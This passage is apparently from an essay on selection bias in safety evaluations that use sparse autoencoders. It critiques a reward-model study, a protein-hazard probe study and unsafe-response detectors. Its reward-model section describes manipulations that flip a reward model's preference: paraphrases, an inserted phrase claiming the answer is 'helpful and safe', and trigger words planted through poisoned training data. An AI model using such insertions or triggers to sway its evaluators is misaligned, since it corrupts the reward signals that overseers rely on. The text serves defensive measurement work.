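Selection can also affect which cases enter the test set. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines reward models that prefer the better of two answers until someone makes a change that should not matter. The change can be a paraphrase, an added phrase such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users", or a trigger word an attacker has planted through the training data. The researchers used SAEs to detect these manipulated pairs and restore the original preference.

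They trained one SAE for each layer they studied and don't report best-of-N selection or repeating the training with other seeds. The detector is a small neural network that takes the differences between the two answers' latents as input. They trained it on 70% of the pairs until it stopped improving, and tested it on the other 30%. They don't describe a validation set, so it is unclear which data they used to decide when to stop.

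If early stopping used the test data, the reported scores are too high, but probably not by much. For paraphrases on Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, the detector had an accuracy of 94.6% on about 350 test examples, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. Even the best of 20 independent scores would be only about two points too high, and scores from neighbouring stages of training are far from independent, which makes the inflation smaller. A detector trained the same way on raw activations had an accuracy of 50.9%, and that gap is too large for early stopping to explain.

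The selection of test pairs matters more when the researchers try to restore preferences. They kept only pairs that the reward model ranked correctly before the manipulation and wrongly afterwards, so its accuracy on these pairs is 100% before and 0% after. For paraphrases, the rewriting stopped as soon as the preference flipped, so the model probably misranks many of these pairs by only a small margin, and almost any disturbance could flip some of them back.

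A control experiment in the paper supports this explanation. On one reward model, the researchers suppressed the 200 latents that the manipulation had activated most, and then repeated the test with 200 latents picked at random. These are the shares of manipulated pairs for which each method restored the correct preference:

| Manipulation | Selected latents | Random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 35.4% | 34.8% |
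| Added phrase | 50.4% | 27.0% |
| Trigger word | 95.1% | 14.1% |

For paraphrases, the selected latents beat random ones by only about one pair out of 158, so comparing their 35.4% with the starting point of 0% would overstate the effect of selection. The method also replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which may flip some preferences by itself. For trigger words, the selected latents clearly did better than random ones.

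The researchers also chose the strength of each correction. They tried four settings per method and reported one that gave a good balance across models and datasets. They describe only training and test data for this step, not a separate validation set. But they used the same setting for all 18 combinations of reward model, dataset and manipulation, so luck could inflate the results much less than if they had picked the best setting for each combination. Some of those combinations have very few test cases. The highest recovery rate for paraphrases, 82.1%, comes from 28 pairs and has a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 92%.

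### The best of five layers

*VFUSE* (Yu and Olson, 2026) used SAEs to look for signs of hazardous proteins inside two models: RFdiffusion3, which designs proteins, and RoseTTAFold3, which predicts their shapes. Yu and Olson trained one SAE at each of five blocks and report no repeats with other seeds. They trained the SAEs on proteins outside the labelled dataset, which is good practice, and then trained probes to separate hazardous proteins, such as toxins, from harmless ones.

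They scored the probes by cross-validation with the data in five parts. Proteins from one family resemble each other, so a probe can score well by recognising a family it has already seen. To prevent this, Yu and Olson also ran a version that kept similar proteins in the same part. These are the average AUROCs from that stricter version:

| Model and block | Raw activations | SAE latents | Difference |
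|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion3, block 6 | 0.592 | 0.599 | +0.007 |
| RFdiffusion3, block 8 | 0.718 | 0.699 | −0.019 |
| RFdiffusion3, block 12 | 0.763 | 0.817 | +0.054 |
| RoseTTAFold3, block 12 | 0.738 | 0.706 | −0.032 |
| RoseTTAFold3, block 16 | 0.776 | 0.758 | −0.018 |

The paper's main claim rests on block 12 of RFdiffusion3, where the SAE helped most. Yu and Olson acknowledge that it made little difference or did worse at the other blocks. The average difference across all five blocks is −0.002. If the SAEs had no effect on average and chance produced a spread this wide, the largest of five differences would be about 0.04. The difference of 0.054 at block 12 is therefore weak evidence that this block differs from the others.

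The scores at block 12 also varied widely across the five parts, with standard deviations of 0.102 for the SAE probe and 0.136 for the raw probe. The abstract describes the SAE probes at certain blocks as significantly better. In a paired t-test, a difference of 0.054 would be significant only if the two probes' scores correlated above about 0.97 across the five parts. That is possible, since both probes were tested on the same proteins, but Yu and Olson don't report the correlation or a test of the difference.

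They offer two other reasons to focus on block 12. It had the most latents with a significant link to hazard, and its SAE probe lost little when similar proteins had to stay together. The second reason is weak because the SAE probe at block 8 lost the same amount, 0.060, and both RoseTTAFold3 probes at block 16 lost less. Neither reason is independent of the original result, because all the evidence comes from the same proteins.

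A second dataset of 1,200 sequences from a toxicity database provides a partial check. The SAE probes did better on it at both RoseTTAFold3 blocks, by 0.041 and 0.017, whereas they had done worse at both on the first dataset. The researchers could not test RFdiffusion3 on the second dataset because they had no protein structures for it.

The search for individual latents is better protected against luck. Yu and Olson tested all 12,288 latents at each block and corrected for the number of tests. The best latent at block 12 had an AUROC of 0.819. With a dataset of this size, the best of 12,288 useless latents would reach about 0.64 at most, so chance alone can't explain the result. The 0.819 is probably still slightly too high, because Yu and Olson describe no separate data for scoring the latents they picked. The correction also treats proteins as independent, so it overstates the evidence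 if many come from the same families.

Steering can test a latent without reusing the selection score. If the latent matters to how the model designs hazardous proteins, changing it should alter the designs. In preliminary experiments by Yu and Olson, steering did not change a separate classifier's hazard ratings of the output. The probe may still be valid, since a latent can be useful for detection without controlling what the model produces, but the detection claim still depends on a small dataset.

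### Is selection bias small beside other problems?

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that selection bias is a minor concern, because weak baselines and changes in the data distort safety results far more. The evidence on changes in the data supports much of that argument. The middle column below gives rough upper estimates of the bias, calculated from the sample sizes and the number of choices:

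| Study and change in the data | Possible selection bias | Score before and after the change |
|---|---|---|
| *Local Sparsity*, LLaMA3 8B: new kinds of harmless text | a few thousandths | AUROC 0.937 to 0.712 |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models*: paraphrases by a different language model | 2 points | accuracy 94.6% to 72.5% |
| Yu and Olson, block 12: no similar proteins in training | 0.05 | AUROC 0.877 to 0.817 |

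The two scores in the first row are not exactly comparable, because the second also counts false alarms on the new text and combines the unsafe examples differently. But the false alarms are a serious problem. A threshold set to flag 5% of familiar safe responses flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless ones, depending on the language model.

A change in the data can also make a detector's threshold unsuitable with little effect on how the detector ranks examples. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested its detector on added phrases with new wording. Accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1%, but AUROC fell only from 0.984 to 0.975, so the detector still scored manipulated pairs above normal ones in nearly all comparisons. Most of the lost accuracy came from a threshold that no longer suited the data.

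Weak baselines can inflate results as much as selection can. Kantamneni and colleagues at first found SAEs promising for several other tasks, such as spotting mislabelled data, but then got similar results from simple methods without SAEs. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, the two main SAE methods had average AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.909 on the five larger language models, while a Gaussian mixture, a standard statistical model, had 0.903 using the raw activations. The comparison was fair to this baseline, since the researchers tried 20 settings for it and 15 for the simpler SAE method.

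A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples did much better than any of these. On LLaMA3 8B, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 90.5% of unsafe responses, while the simpler SAE method caught 45.7% despite its AUROC of 0.937. For a group that has such labels, choosing the wrong type of detector would do far more damage than choosing an SAE that scored well by chance.

The reward-model study used stronger baselines than most, including a linear probe and a neural network on compressed activations, and the SAE detector beat them all by a wide margin. But every baseline averages the activations over the answer before classifying, whereas the SAE first transforms each token's activations separately. Testing an SAE with random weights would show how much of the gain comes from this per-token step and how much from the learned features.

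Selection bias can still matter, depending on the size of the difference that a group wants to claim. A bias of two points is irrelevant to a gap of 44 points between detectors, but a bias of 0.05 could account for the whole advantage of the SAE at block 12. Even a bias of a few thousandths would matter when comparing SAE detectors with the Gaussian mixture, since the averages differ by only 0.001 and 0.006.

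Small biases also matter more when a detector is very good. Suppose ten detectors each truly miss 1% of harmful requests, and a group tests each on 500 separate cases. The best will probably miss only one or two, which gives an apparent miss rate of about 0.3%. The group overestimates the catch rate by less than one percentage point, but about three times as many harmful requests get through as it expects.

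Selection bias is also much easier to remove than the other problems. A group can set aside some of its labelled cases before making any choices, which requires no new method or extra training. Preparing for changes in the data is harder because nobody knows in advance what the new data will look like. The two problems can also add up, because a lucky choice makes the score on familiar data too high and the detector then does even worse on unfamiliar data.

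The final experiment in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* shows that labels from new data can be especially useful. The researchers used 1% of the unsafe responses and 1% of the new harmless ones to adjust the scores within each cluster. They chose the adjustment's strength by cross-validation within that sample and tested the result on the remaining data. Depending on the language model, the simpler detector's AUROC was between 0.265 and 0.750 before the adjustment and between 0.962 and 0.986 after it. The test responses came from the same new sources as the sample, so a third kind of harmless text could still cause many false alarms.
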